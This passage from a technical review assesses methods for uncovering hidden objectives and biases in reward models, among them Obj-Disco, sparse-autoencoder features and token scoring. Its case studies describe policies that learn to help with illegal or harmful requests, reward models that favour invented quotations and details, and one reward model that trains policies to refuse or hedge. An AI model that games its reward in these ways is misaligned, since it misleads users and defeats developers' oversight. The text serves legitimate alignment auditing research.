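The columns of $E_R$ are the embeddings, $|R|$ is the number of criteria, and $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance. Suppose $\varepsilon^2$ is 0.5 and every embedding has length 1. A single criterion then has a coding rate of 0.549. Adding an exact duplicate leaves the rate at 0.549, while adding an unrelated criterion raises it to 0.693. The method therefore adds the unrelated criterion, and it stops when no candidate raises the rate enough.

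This selection does not depend on how many comparisons a criterion decides. Auto-Rubric could therefore keep an unusual criterion that explains one comparison and drop a common one because it is similar in meaning to another. Inverse Constitutional AI, in contrast, tends to lose rare criteria.

The search needed only 70 comparisons to produce about 60 criteria, which the researchers grouped under five headings. With this rubric, the language model Qwen3-8B scored 80.9% on RewardBench 2, a newer version of RewardBench, while a reward model of the same size trained on 26 million comparisons scored 78.2%. Xie and colleagues conclude that the information in preference data is highly compressible. But the rubric added only 6.5 points to the roughly 74% that Qwen3-8B scored without it, so most of the model's accuracy came from its earlier training rather than from the 70 comparisons.

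Once the search ends, the result is another fixed list, which can omit whatever later models learn that the original 70 comparisons didn't show.

### Features that come before their names

The methods above can test a property only after a language model has put it into words. A sparse autoencoder works in the opposite order. It takes a vector $x$ of a model's internal activations and rewrites it as a much longer vector $z$ in which most entries are zero:

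$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

TopK keeps the largest entries and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts the weights so that the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is as close as possible to $x$. Since only a few entries can be active at once, they tend to correspond to patterns that recur in the data. These entries are the features, which nobody chooses in advance.

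Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, build a reward model called SARM around such a network. They train the autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of a Llama-3 model, using 50 million sequences of general text. They then discard the later layers and train a weight $w_i$ for each feature on ordinary preference data, so that

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{i} w_i\, z_i$$

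where $z_i$ is now the activation of feature $i$ for response $y$ to prompt $x$. The version based on Llama-3 8B has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any response. As in ArmoRM, the breakdown of the reward is exact, but SARM needs no ratings of named attributes. It also avoids the main weakness of Huo and colleagues' probes, because an active feature with a nonzero weight always affects the reward.

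The researchers name the features last. They run SARM on another preference dataset, collect the passages that activate each feature, and ask GPT-4o to describe what the passages have in common. We know exactly how much a feature contributes to the reward, but its name is only a hypothesis about what activates it.

Feature 58353 shows how uncertain a name can be, since its label is so broad that it would be hard to contradict. The feature has a positive weight and the heading "Calculations and programming". GPT-4o described it as covering scientific calculations, programming concepts and "narrative elements with a technical or structured theme", with no significant deviations from the pattern.

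The feature might respond to a confident conclusion instead of technical content. Of the three passages printed with it, two end by stating a final answer in a box, and the third sums up the benefits of a piece of code. The difference would matter to a developer because a wrong answer can also end confidently. Three passages can't show which explanation is right, and neither can a larger collection in which technical answers always end with a confident conclusion.

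Even a correctly named feature may not explain why one response is preferred to another. If both responses to a maths problem contain calculations, a feature for calculations may be equally active in both and cancel out.

Some features get no name. Zhang, Shi and colleagues report that they have fewer interpretable features than the autoencoder has in total, because some features are rarely active and the naming dataset is limited in size. A rare behaviour is likely to depend on rarely active features, so the method may detect an unlisted objective but give the analyst only the feature's number, without a description.

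### Scoring every one-word answer

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, try every possible one-token answer to a prompt, so they don't need a proposer. Tokens are the words, parts of words, punctuation marks and other short strings that make up a language model's fixed vocabulary. The researchers had ten open-source reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a response to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Google's Gemma 2 scored about 256,000 tokens each, and those built on Meta's Llama 3 scored about 128,000.

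Two reward models from the same developer gave very different rankings. The one built on Gemma put "love", "wonder" and "hope" near the top, along with "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every stranger has a life as vivid as one's own. The one built on Llama put "freedom" first and also ranked "opportunity" and "discovery" highly. The Gemma model ranked violent words and slurs lowest, while the Llama model's lowest-ranked items were mostly fragments of computer code.

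Both models also gave very low scores to words for groups of people. "Blacks" was among the Gemma model's lowest-scoring tokens. "Homosexuals" had the second-lowest score in the Llama model's entire vocabulary, below "jihadists". An analyst with "harmlessness" on a fixed list would probably have counted the low scores for slurs as a success and had no reason to check the words for the groups.

The researchers compared the reward models' rankings with those from EloEverything, a website where more than 12,000 people had ranked about 7,500 things, people and concepts by choosing between pairs. These users ranked "Black people" about 200th, while the reward models ranked it 6,591st on average. The users aren't a representative sample, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. Christian and colleagues suggest that words for these groups appear too often in the rejected responses that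 teach reward models to be harmless, but they didn't have the training records to confirm this.

ArmoRM, one of the ten reward models, ranked *Gödel, Escher, Bach* first among the website's items. The book is about minds and mathematics, and no one would have predicted this ranking from the names of ArmoRM's 19 attributes.

These scores are direct measurements, since changing the answer while keeping the prompt the same changes the reward by that amount. But the explanations for the scores are correlational, because two words differ in many ways. For example, more common words tended to score higher. After the researchers controlled for how positive or negative each word was, this held for five of the ten models when the prompt asked for the greatest thing, and for eight when it asked for the worst. But common words might have other properties that raise their scores.

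The search is complete only for one-token answers to the chosen prompts. Covering every two-token answer from Gemma's vocabulary would require about 65 billion scores per prompt. For longer answers, Christian and colleagues used an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise or lower the reward, but it can miss the answers with the highest and lowest rewards. People rarely use chatbots for one-word answers, so it is unclear how much these preferences affect a policy in ordinary use. Nobody can read 256,000 scores closely, so what the analyst notices still depends partly on which scores they examine.

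An open-ended search had found the contrast between "love" and "freedom", which led to a second study. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) measured the contrast with a list that psychologists had already compiled of words for agency, such as "success" and "ability", and words for communion, such as "family" and "friendship". Across 54 prompts, reward models built on Llama favoured agency words more, and communion words less, than those built on Gemma did.

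The researchers found the same difference in Llama and Gemma themselves, before any reward training. To compare two language models, they gave each token the score

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that Gemma and Llama give to the token as an answer. The first factor keeps tokens that neither model would use from dominating the results. Suppose Gemma gives one word a probability of 40% and Llama gives it 10%. Its score is −0.35. If a meaningless token falls from one in a billion to one in a trillion, the difference in logarithms is five times as large, but its score is almost zero. On this measure, "Freedom" had the highest score of all when the researchers compared the small versions of the two models. "Love" had the second-lowest, after a formatting symbol. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of larger and smaller versions.

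The researchers then trained reward models built on Llama and Gemma, using identical preference data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed early in training but never closed. With a second dataset, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to offset the gap, and a reward model built on Qwen still differed from the other two after that many. Since only the starting model varied, this is causal evidence that a reward model's preferences come partly from the language model it was built on.

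This result limits every method that relies on preference data alone. Inverse Constitutional AI could recover every rule the annotators followed and still miss the preference for freedom, because that preference didn't come from the annotators.

### When a search finds nothing

An open-ended search can also find nothing, and that result is hard to interpret. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) describes a method for finding superficial patterns that go with a label, such as a word that appears mostly in texts of one class. A language model proposes each pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. Running the code checks every text exactly, so the method doesn't need an LLM judge. The method tests each pattern on one part of the data and retests those that pass on another part, with a correction for the number of patterns.

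They ran this search on the six subsets of RewardBench 2. In the focus subset, nine of the ten strongest patterns concerned structure, such as length and formatting, rather than particular words, and they mostly indicated a rejected response. In the factuality subset, headings were informative, and in the maths subset, a teacherly opening was associated with the preferred response. A standard list might include length, but probably not a teacherly opening. This part of the study didn't use a reward model, so the patterns describe only the benchmark's labels.

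None of the 95 candidate patterns survived in the sixth subset, which covers following precise instructions. Ravuru and Srivastava say discovery alone can't show whether the subset has no superficial signal or has one that their code can't express.

This kind of search could miss some patterns. Suppose one prompt asks for fewer than 50 words and another asks for at least 500. Length may decide both comparisons, but the shorter response wins one and the longer response wins the other, so length alone doesn't predict the winner across the subset. Code that reads the limit from each prompt and counts the words would reveal the connection, but only if the proposer writes it. A true-or-false test of this kind may not be able to capture other properties, such as style or topic. A real but weak pattern could also fail the statistical tests if the subset is too small.

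A model may not rely on the patterns that do survive. Ravuru and Srivastava tested this on older text classifiers by removing a pattern from a text and checking whether the prediction changed. They found ten patterns in the training data for a task about whether one sentence contradicts another. BERT relied on nine of them, and RoBERTa, a similar classifier, relied on six. Neither relied on the combination of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, even though this combination multiplied the odds of a contradiction label by ten.

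Another of their tests used a dataset of online comments in which human annotators had marked mentions of eight identity groups, because toxicity classifiers often make mistakes on such comments. Without seeing those marks, the search found six of the eight groups but missed "male" and "female". It also found three patterns that people hadn't listed: derogatory language, interjections, and frequent use of "you".

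## A direct comparison of fixed lists and open-ended discovery

An open-ended search can find objectives that nobody thought to list, but it may also miss objectives that a list would have caught. Chen and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same trained model with Obj-Disco. In their main test, the open-ended search reported a misaligned objective in 58.8% of trials, and a version limited to a fixed list of 15 objectives reported one in 44.1%. With 34 trials per method, chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The fixed list was also unusual, because a language model had drafted it from the trained model's own responses.

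### How Obj-Disco searches

Obj-Disco needs the reward, a set of prompts, and usually four or five checkpoints from the training run. It adapts matching pursuit, an algorithm that Mallat and Zhang published in 1993 for describing a complicated signal as a sum of a few simple waves. Matching pursuit picks the wave that best fits the signal, subtracts it, and repeats this on the remainder. In Obj-Disco, the signal is the reward and each wave is an objective in plain English.

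The algorithm measures its progress with a quantity called Obj-Error:

$$\text{Obj-Error} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(R^*(x,y) - C(r_1(x,y), \ldots, r_n(x,y))\big)^2\Big]}$$

Here $R^*$ is the true reward, $r_1$ to $r_n$ are the scores on the objectives found so far, and $C$ is the function that combines them. The expectation averages over prompts and checkpoint $t$'s responses to them, and $T$ is the number of checkpoints. Obj-Error is therefore the typical size of the residual, so a lower value generally means higher coverage.

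Each round of the search has five steps:

1. Draw 100 random prompts and measure how badly the current objectives predict the reward at each checkpoint.
2. Keep the 25 prompts with the largest average error.
3. Show these prompts to a language model, the proposer, a few at a time and with the responses from every checkpoint. Ask it what the policy seems to be optimizing for, apart from the objectives already found.
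4. Score responses on each proposed objective and pick the one that reduces Obj-Error the most.
5. Check that LLM judges can score the objective consistently and that its average score follows a predictable trend during training. Add the objective if it passes, and go on to the next round without it if it fails.

The search stops when it has as many objectives as the analyst asked for. Chen and colleagues normally use a linear regression for the function $C$, and they got similar results with gradient boosting and a small neural network. Chen and colleagues don't allow negative weights. If the reward penalises repetition, for example, the proposer has to suggest "reduce repetition", because "increase repetition" would get a weight of zero.

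Step 4 requires a rubric for every candidate. A language model writes a poor, a middling and a good response to one prompt from the dataset, then uses these examples to write a rubric with five bands, from 1–2 up to 9–10. An LLM judge scores responses against this rubric. Open-ended discovery therefore still depends on rubrics, and the generated rubric defines what an objective such as "increase directness" means.

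### Where the search can go wrong

Choosing one objective at a time works badly when a vague phrase covers two objectives. In the earlier example, the reward equals $0.6d + 0.3p$, and detail and permissiveness have a correlation of 0.5. Detail alone gives coverage of 89%. A candidate that mixes the two equally, perhaps "willingness to give detailed answers", would give 96%, so the algorithm would pick the mixture. Adding permissiveness in the next round could then raise coverage by less than 4 points, and there would be little left for the proposer to explain.

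Something like this may have happened in a simplified version of Obj-Disco that used only the first and last checkpoints. One run gave a weight of 0.90 to "increase willingness to generate detailed responses". On prompts about crime, that phrase could describe better explanations, fewer refusals or both.

The checks in step 5 are also weaker than they appear. The test of whether people can understand an objective uses several LLM judges instead of people, so it mainly measures whether language models agree. In the user study mentioned earlier, 15 participants gave 400 scores. These had a correlation of 0.497 with the models' scores, so one set accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other.

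To pass the trend check, the average score has to fit one of four curves, such as a straight line or a rise that levels off. Two of the curves have three adjustable parameters, which is a lot for four or five checkpoints. The thresholds for the two checks are 0.15 and 0.12. Scores run from 0 to 1 and the trend error is defined using the square of each miss, so even the stricter threshold would allow the average score to miss the curve by about a third of the scale. Few objectives are therefore likely to fail.

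The proposer also starts with three example objectives in its instructions: minimize harmful content, increase the specificity of details, and improve clarity and coherence. The instructions also give "Maximize harmful content" as an example of direct wording. That example might lead the proposer to look for harmful trends, which would help it catch real ones but could also produce false alarms.

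### Tests with three known objectives

Chen and colleagues first tested Obj-Disco on rewards they built themselves. An LLM judge scored each response on three objectives, and the reward was the average score. The objectives were thoroughness, clarity and family-friendly language for summaries of forum posts, and thoroughness, clarity and ethics for conversations. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B on these rewards with both PPO and GRPO.

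They compared Obj-Disco with two simpler searches. Zero-Shot gives the proposer a set of responses to 25 random prompts and asks once for the full set of objectives. Iter-Filter, which borrows from VibeCheck, collects many proposals, picks from them at random and drops any that fail the checks in step 5. If too few remain, it goes back to the prompts with the largest residuals.

A search could describe the right objective in different words, so the researchers didn't score the methods by matching text. They trained a new policy on the discovered objectives and measured how much of the true reward it earned:

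$$\text{Model-Fit} = \frac{\text{average true reward of the policy trained on the discovered objectives}}{\text{average true reward of the policy trained on the true reward}}$$

Obj-Disco was the only method whose Model-Fit was consistently above 90%. Zero-Shot sometimes came close, but its results varied more from run to run. Obj-Disco scored higher than both alternatives in most settings, though not all.

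The conversation test was easier than it looks, because its three objectives are almost the same as the three examples in the proposer's instructions. The objectives were ethics, thoroughness and clarity, and the examples were minimizing harmful content, specific details and clarity. A proposer that only repeated its examples would have done well, so the result is weak evidence that Obj-Disco can find an objective that nobody has suggested to it. The comparison between the three methods is still fair, because they all used essentially the same instructions.

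The tests on existing reward models don't have this problem, since nobody knows the correct list. Chen and colleagues used a reward model based on DeBERTaV3 for conversations and summaries, and one from the Skywork family for a mixture of maths, code and safety. They also trained their own reward model to prefer responses that sound friendly and witty, "like a close friend". Model-Fit was again above 90%.

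### What retraining can establish

In the abstract, Chen and colleagues say that Obj-Disco "consistently captures > 90% of reward behavior". The figure is Model-Fit, so it doesn't mean that the objectives account for 90% of the variation in reward. Coverage and Model-Fit can differ widely. For instance, a policy might earn nearly all the available reward by writing longer answers, even though length accounts for only half of the variation among ordinary responses.

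The formula also does not account for the reward the policy earned before training. Suppose the untrained policy earns an average reward of 8, the original trained policy 10, and the policy trained on the discovered objectives 9. Model-Fit is 90%, but the discovered objectives reproduce only half of the improvement. Adding 10 to every score would raise Model-Fit to 95% without changing how the reward model ranks responses. A better measure would divide the new policy's improvement by the original policy's improvement, which gives 50% with or without the added 10.

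Retraining is still a more demanding test than fitting a regression, because the analyst changes the reward and observes what the policy learns. If a policy trained on the discovered objectives earned little of the true reward, the analyst would know the explanation missed something important.

A high Model-Fit is harder to interpret, because different rewards can produce the same behaviour. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2026) call this non-identifiability in *The Alignment Auditor* and describe it as a fundamental ambiguity in inferring rewards from behaviour. They criticise methods that return a single, overconfident estimate of the reward. On dangerous prompts, a policy trained only to give more detail might also become more permissive, since a refusal contains few details. The new policy could then match the original one even if permissiveness was missing from the list. Omitting permissiveness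 would also have little effect on Model-Fit if its weight was low.

Chen and colleagues also asked people to compare the retrained policies. Sixteen participants made 480 judgements in total. For each one, a participant saw a response from the original trained model and chose the most similar of four other responses.

| Source of the response | How often participants chose it |
|---|---|
| Policy trained on Obj-Disco's objectives | 35.6% |
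| Policy trained on Zero-Shot's objectives | 27.1% |
| Untrained base model | 20.6% |
| Policy trained on Iter-Filter's objectives | 16.7% |

Random choices would give 25% each. Obj-Disco came first, and its lead over Zero-Shot was statistically significant (reported p < 0.01). That may overstate the certainty, because each participant made about 30 choices and the test treats all 480 as independent. Participants preferred one of the other three responses almost two thirds of the time, so the policy trained on Obj-Disco's objectives did not closely reproduce the original. Iter-Filter did worse than no training, which suggests that a poor set of objectives can move a model away from the behaviour those objectives are supposed to explain.

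### The search for a misaligned objective

Chen and colleagues compared open-ended discovery with fixed lists in a case study. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO, using an open-source reward model that scores helpfulness. The prompts came from the part of HH-RLHF that Anthropic had collected to make models harmless. Many of these prompts invite a harmful answer, so rewarding only helpfulness could easily train the model to give one.

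For the fixed-list versions, the researchers kept Obj-Disco's selection step but replaced the proposer with a list of 3 or 15 objectives written before the search began. This is a good design because it changes the source of the candidates without changing the selection rule. A language model then classified each reported objective as misaligned or not. The table shows the share of 34 trials in which each method reported at least one misaligned objective.

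| Method | Source of the candidates | Trials with a misaligned objective |
|---|---|---|
| Obj-Disco | Proposals based on the worst-predicted prompts | 58.8% |
| Fixed list of 15 | A list written before the search | 44.1% |
| Obj-Disco with random sampling | Proposals based on random prompts | 32.4% |
| Fixed list of 3 | A list written before the search | 23.5% |
| Iter-Filter | Random choices from the proposals that pass the checks | 20.6% |
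| Zero-Shot | One request based on 25 random prompts | 0% |

Obj-Disco found a misaligned objective in 20 trials, and the list of 15 did so in 15 trials. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about a third of the time (p = 0.33). A study would need roughly 180 trials per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size. Obj-Disco's advantage over the list of 3 is much clearer (p ≈ 0.006 on the same test).

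Three of the four open-ended methods found misaligned objectives less often than the longer list of 15 did. The difference is clear for Zero-Shot and less certain for Iter-Filter (p = 0.07). For Obj-Disco with random sampling, the difference (11 trials against 15) could easily be due to chance.

The choice of prompts seems to have mattered a great deal. Obj-Disco's success rate fell from 58.8% to 32.4% when the proposer saw random prompts instead of the ones with the largest residuals, a difference on the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05). This makes sense if the first objective found is a common one, such as detail, because random prompts will mostly show that objective again, while badly predicted prompts are more likely to show a different one. In one run, Zero-Shot reported "factual accuracy and informative detail" and "coherence and relevance", the sort of criteria any standard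 rubric would include.

The abstract says that Obj-Disco can identify misaligned incentives but omits that a fixed list found them nearly as often. In the lay summary on the conference website, Chen and colleagues go further and say that Obj-Disco "consistently" caught the model becoming more permissive about illegal activities, which other methods "failed to detect". But Obj-Disco missed a misaligned objective in 41.2% of trials, which isn't very consistent. The claim about other methods fits the first version of the paper better, in which Obj-Disco succeeded in three of four trials and no other method succeeded in more than one of its four. With 34 trials, Obj-Disco's success rate fell from 75% to 58.8%, and the rate for the fixed list of 15 rose from 25% to 44.1%.

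### What was on the fixed lists

Chen and colleagues made the lists they call pre-defined in much the same way as the open-ended searches make theirs. They repeatedly showed a language model the policy's responses to three prompts and asked for two objectives, until they had 20 that passed the checks for interpretability and trend. Each trial then used 3 or 15 of the 20, drawn at random. The researchers say a developer might currently do this, but Jiang and colleagues and the makers of HelpSteer chose their attributes differently.

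The pool included "amplify speculation and guessing in uncertain contexts", "increase normalization and casual framing of unethical behavior" and "amplify normalization of controversial or offensive content", which few people would put in a rubric before looking at a model. The experiment therefore compares proposals made once, from a few random examples, with proposals made repeatedly, from examples that the current list explains badly. It doesn't test a rubric written without seeing the policy's responses. Such a rubric would probably have done worse on unexpected behaviours.

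A human expert might have done better on this problem, though. Anyone who knew that the reward was for helpfulness and the prompts were about harmful subjects would probably have put "helps with harmful requests" near the top of the list. Permissiveness about crime is one of the best-known failures of language models, so finding it is a weak test of whether a search can discover an "unknown unknown". The study did not include a list written by safety specialists, which is the comparison a developer would most like to see.

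The 15-item list also seems to have failed for a reason other than omission. All three quoted objectives appear to meet the study's definition of misaligned. If every trial drew from this same pool of 20, about 99% of the 15-item lists contained at least one of them. Yet the method reported a misaligned objective in only 44.1% of trials, so in most of the failures a misaligned objective was on the list but the algorithm didn't select it. It may have selected a correlated objective, such as detail, instead. Better prompts or a different selection rule might fix that, but adding more criteria wouldn't.

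### How the study counted misalignment

The LLM judge that counted misaligned objectives used its own fixed list of seven categories: harmful content, information hazards, problems with truthfulness, bias, weaker safety, manipulation, and sycophancy. So even this study of open-ended discovery would not have counted an unexpected kind of harm that fell outside those categories.

The judge saw only the wording of each objective, not the responses. It was instructed to be conservative and accept anything with a harmless interpretation. For example, "increase specificity in location or identity details" counts as aligned under its instructions. In one early run, Obj-Disco reported "increase provision of explicit personal or sensitive details", which could describe the same behaviour but sounds much worse. In a run with random sampling, it reported "increase factual specificity about poisons"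 with a weight of 0.23. This could be serious on prompts about poisoning people, but under the conservative rule it might well pass as ordinary detail.

Successful trials didn't all find the same thing either. Three of Obj-Disco's first four runs succeeded, one finding illegal or unethical acts (weight 0.08), another personal or sensitive details (0.11) and the third prejudiced language (0.10). The run that found prejudiced language also reported a slight decrease in explicit endorsement of illegal or harmful activities. A developer who ran the search once would have seen only one of these descriptions and might have fixed the wrong problem. Repeating the search would help. If trials are independent, two runs would find at least one misaligned objective 83% of the time and three runs 93%.

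### False discoveries

Extra runs also create more chances for false discoveries, and Chen and colleagues don't report how often Obj-Disco makes them. They say they inspected samples from the final checkpoint to confirm the misaligned behaviours Obj-Disco had identified, but they give no counts. We therefore don't know in how many of the 20 successful trials Obj-Disco described something the policy had learned.

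If three of the 20 objectives in the pool were misaligned, picking three at random would include a misaligned one 40% of the time. The list of 15 did so in 44.1% of trials. The selection step may still have been responding to real changes in the policy, but the success rate alone doesn't show that. One useful control would be to run every method on a policy whose training had rewarded nothing harmful.

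In one controlled test, the reward had three known objectives (thoroughness, ethics and clarity), but the researchers asked Obj-Disco for five. The first three answers matched the true objectives well. The other two, empathetic engagement and personalized follow-up questions, were not part of the reward. Chen and colleagues describe these as related or narrower objectives that turn up when the method searches for ways to reduce the remaining error. An analyst who didn't know the true reward could easily have mistaken them for part of it.

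The researchers recommend adding objectives one at a time and stopping when the error no longer falls by much or when a new objective repeats an old one. This would limit the number of spurious objectives, but it could also end the search before it reached a harmful objective with a small weight. For example, adding permissiveness, which has a weight of 0.08, would hardly reduce the error.

### Repairing the reward

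A discovered objective is more useful if a developer can do something about it. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues describe a repair based on one run of the case study, which had reported these objectives:

- relevance and factual informativeness (0.24)
- explicitness and directness (0.06)
- detail and elaboration in descriptions of illegal activity (0.52)

The researchers replaced the last of these with "reduce facilitation of illegal or harmful advice" and trained a model on the edited list. They then ran Obj-Disco ten times on the new model, and none of the runs reported a misaligned objective.

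The ten clean runs are also some evidence against constant false alarms. If Obj-Disco reported misaligned objectives 58.8% of the time whatever the policy had learned, the chance of ten clean runs would be about 1 in 7,000. But ten runs are too few to rule out a lower rate of false alarms, since a rate of 25% would still produce ten clean runs about 6% of the time.

The experiment doesn't fully test the repair. The researchers trained the new model on the edited objectives instead of the original reward model, so two things changed at once. Training another model on the unedited list would have shown whether replacing the harmful objective made the difference. The researchers also don't report how often the new model complied with harmful requests or how much helpfulness it lost. Their evidence that the behaviour is gone is that Obj-Disco no longer finds it, but the method missed the original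 behaviour in two out of five trials and might well miss a weaker form.

### Examples to go with each objective

A phrase such as "increase directness" is hard to interpret by itself, so Obj-Disco also illustrates each objective with a few prompts and shows how the responses changed during training. It favours prompts on which the score follows the overall trend, and sets of prompts that cover different subjects. To measure coverage, it groups similar prompts and adds up the square roots of the number chosen from each group. The first prompt from a group adds 1 to the total and the second adds only 0.41, so a prompt on a new subject is usually worth more than another on a subject already covered.

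Twenty participants saw four such examples and picked the right objective from four options. They were right 39.9% of the time with Obj-Disco's examples and 25.5% of the time with random ones; guessing would give 25%. Obj-Disco's examples clearly helped, but most answers were still wrong. The wrong options were supposed to be unrelated to the right one, which should have made the task fairly easy.

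One published example illustrates the label "provide more concrete examples and details" with a question about microbes that make methane from carbon dioxide. The response names three suitable microbes at the first checkpoint, one at the third and two at the last, so the number of examples doesn't rise. The fourth response is a long list that repeats names such as "Methanocaldococcus maripus", apparently a garbled form of the real species *Methanococcus maripaludis*. A developer who read only the label would think the policy was becoming more informative and would miss the sign that it may also be learning to make up names.

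### Using the method on other models

Open-ended discovery makes models harder to compare, as Chen and colleagues' comparison of three reward models shows. They ran Obj-Disco three times for each model, using the same conversations and the same starting policy. The DeBERTaV3 model's largest weights were on factual accuracy (0.66) and reducing explicit and inappropriate content (0.48). The largest weights for a Skywork model with 3 billion parameters were on coherent and logical explanations (1.20) and empathy (0.44). Its objectives also included avoiding harmful questions, while a smaller Skywork model's included being ambiguous about controversial topics and adding disclaimers. The researchers conclude that the larger Skywork model trains a policy to refuse and the smaller one trains it to hedge.

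Scores for "safety" on a fixed list might not have shown this difference. But the results don't establish that the other two reward models give no weight to empathy, because the search may not have proposed it in their three runs. In the case study, even repeated runs on one reward model produced different objectives. It would be better to pool the discovered objectives and score the responses from all three policies on the combined list. The analyst would then be using a fixed list again, though one that came from the models.

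Obj-Disco needs checkpoints from the training run, which outsiders don't have for closed models and which take up a lot of storage for very large ones. By contrast, Jiang and colleagues' edits need only the reward model. Scoring one objective on 100 prompts and five checkpoints takes 500 judgements, and the search also scores many candidates that it rejects. To keep the cost down, Chen and colleagues use cheap models such as GPT-4o-mini, whose mistakes and biases can affect both the proposals and the scores. They also warn that the results may depend on the thresholds for the two checks, and that policies from early in training may follow instructions too poorly to show a clear trend.

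## Tests with planted objectives and biases

An analyst who searches an ordinary model can count the objectives the search finds but not the ones it misses, because nobody has the complete list. Experimenters can avoid this problem by planting an objective or a bias, which means deliberately building it into the model, and then checking whether a search finds it. If they plant ten and the search finds seven, its recall is 70%. They can also measure false alarms if some of the test models have nothing planted in them. Obj-Disco's controlled tests used three fairly ordinary planted objectives at a time. Other researchers have planted stranger ones and trained the model to hide them.

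### A search for reward model biases

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, look for attributes that a reward model likes and people don't. Claude Sonnet 4.5 acts as the judge in place of people. To test an attribute $A$, a language model edits a response to add it and changes as little else as possible. The reward model and the judge then compare the two versions:

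$$R(A) = \text{average of } \big[r(x, y_{\text{with } A}) - r(x, y_{\text{without } A})\big]$$

$$J(A) = \text{share of pairs in which the judge prefers } y_{\text{with } A}$$

An attribute counts as a bias if $R(A) > 0$ and $J(A) < 0.5$. If adding jokes raises the reward by 0.5 on average but the judge prefers the version with jokes only 20% of the time, the reward model has a bias towards jokes.

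The main experiments used Skywork-V2-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2 at the time. Each search covers one topic, because preferences can depend on what the user asks for. Reformatting a response as a list changed its reward by 0.02 on average over a broad mix of prompts, but raised it by 2.30 when users wanted a how-to guide.

The search has five steps:

1. Six open-source language models answer the prompts, and the reward model scores their answers.
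2. A language model, the proposer, reads several answers to the same prompt and suggests attributes that go with the scores. It sees the scores upside down, so the answers with the highest rewards look like the worst ones. This encourages it to look for faults. After merging similar suggestions, the search starts with 64 candidates.
3. Another language model edits answers to add each candidate attribute, and the reward model and the judge compare the versions.
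4. The search keeps the 16 candidates with the best combinations of high reward and low approval from the judge.
5. A language model writes four variations of each survivor, and the search goes back to step 3.

The search ends by retesting the best candidates on new prompts, using three language models from different companies to make the edits. The researchers then remove duplicates and keep only the candidates they consider undesirable.

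### Recall on injected biases

To find out what the search might miss, Wang and colleagues injected biases towards three attributes that simple code can detect: opening with a word like "Sure", section headings, and lists. They used the same reward model as both the reward model under study and the judge. Whenever an attribute was present, they added a fixed amount to the first score and subtracted it from the judge's score. They also added random noise to represent the effects of all other attributes. They then checked whether the proposer in step 2 suggested the right attribute.

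Recall depended heavily on how common the attribute was. The proposer did best when many of the sampled answers had the attribute and many lacked it. Each success rate comes from only ten trials, so five successes would be compatible with a true rate from 24% to 76%.

The proposer could suggest the opening word even when the noise was much larger than the injected bias. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the proposer doesn't only suggest attributes that separate high scores from low ones. It may mention any feature that stands out, so this result may not reflect good recall. All three attributes are also common enough that a fixed list of formatting habits would probably include them. The researchers conclude that their search probably hasn't missed any "obvious and pervasive biases", but the test provides little evidence about unusual ones.

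Random noise is also an easier obstacle than the correlated attributes in a real reward model, because more samples will average it out.

### Refining candidates or proposing more

Wang and colleagues also tested whether refining candidates over several rounds helps. They compared three searches with 320 candidates each. The first ran for five rounds with four variations per survivor, and the second for three rounds with eight. The third, a best-of-N search, generated all 320 candidates, including variations, before there were any test results, and then kept the best.

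They scored each search by adding up the strengths of the biases it found, with a discount for repetition:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i R(A_i)\,\big(1 - \text{highest similarity to a stronger bias}\big)$$

Two biases with strengths of 2 and 1.5 together score 3.2 if the similarity of their descriptions is 0.2, but only 2.15 if it is 0.9. The five-round search did best and the best-of-N search did worst, and this pattern was roughly the same across topics. The researchers only had the resources to run each search once, so they treat these results as suggestive.

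The strangest bias they found shows how refinement can help. On questions about politics, the search went through these attributes:

| Round | Attribute | Average change in reward | Judge prefers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

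The reward model gave lower scores to responses with the first two attributes, so a search that immediately dropped every candidate with a negative effect would never have reached the third. None of the sampled answers had triple spaces. A search that edits responses can therefore find preferences for features that none of its sampled responses have, which Obj-Disco can't do. The search still needed some luck, because the idea came from a single answer with a typing error.

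### Biases in Skywork-V2-8B

The full search produced 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. On a final set of new prompts, 10 of the 17 candidates had statistically significant effects on both the reward model and the judge. The final test was stricter than the earlier ones, so the effects of some of the other 7 may be real but weak.

One confirmed bias was that, on questions about events that never happened, the reward model preferred answers with a made-up quotation from a named official. The search found only this special case, but Wang and colleagues suspected a broader problem, so they wrote their own attribute, which asked for false but plausible details about the event. Adding such details raised the reward by 2.52 on average, which under the usual formula predicts a 93% chance that a person would prefer the version with the invented details. The judge preferred that version in only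 15.6% of pairs.

Some of the other confirmed biases may not be faults. When users asked for support for a conspiracy theory, the reward model favoured answers that suggested seeing a mental health professional if the topic was causing distress. When they asked for help with unethical behaviour, it favoured answers with a short checklist for reporting that behaviour. Many people would call both good advice. The search has no fixed list of attributes, but it relies on a single judge to decide what is bad, so it would miss any bias that the judge shares with the reward model.

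A policy may also never learn these biases, for example if it never writes triple spaces during training.

### Anthropic's auditing game

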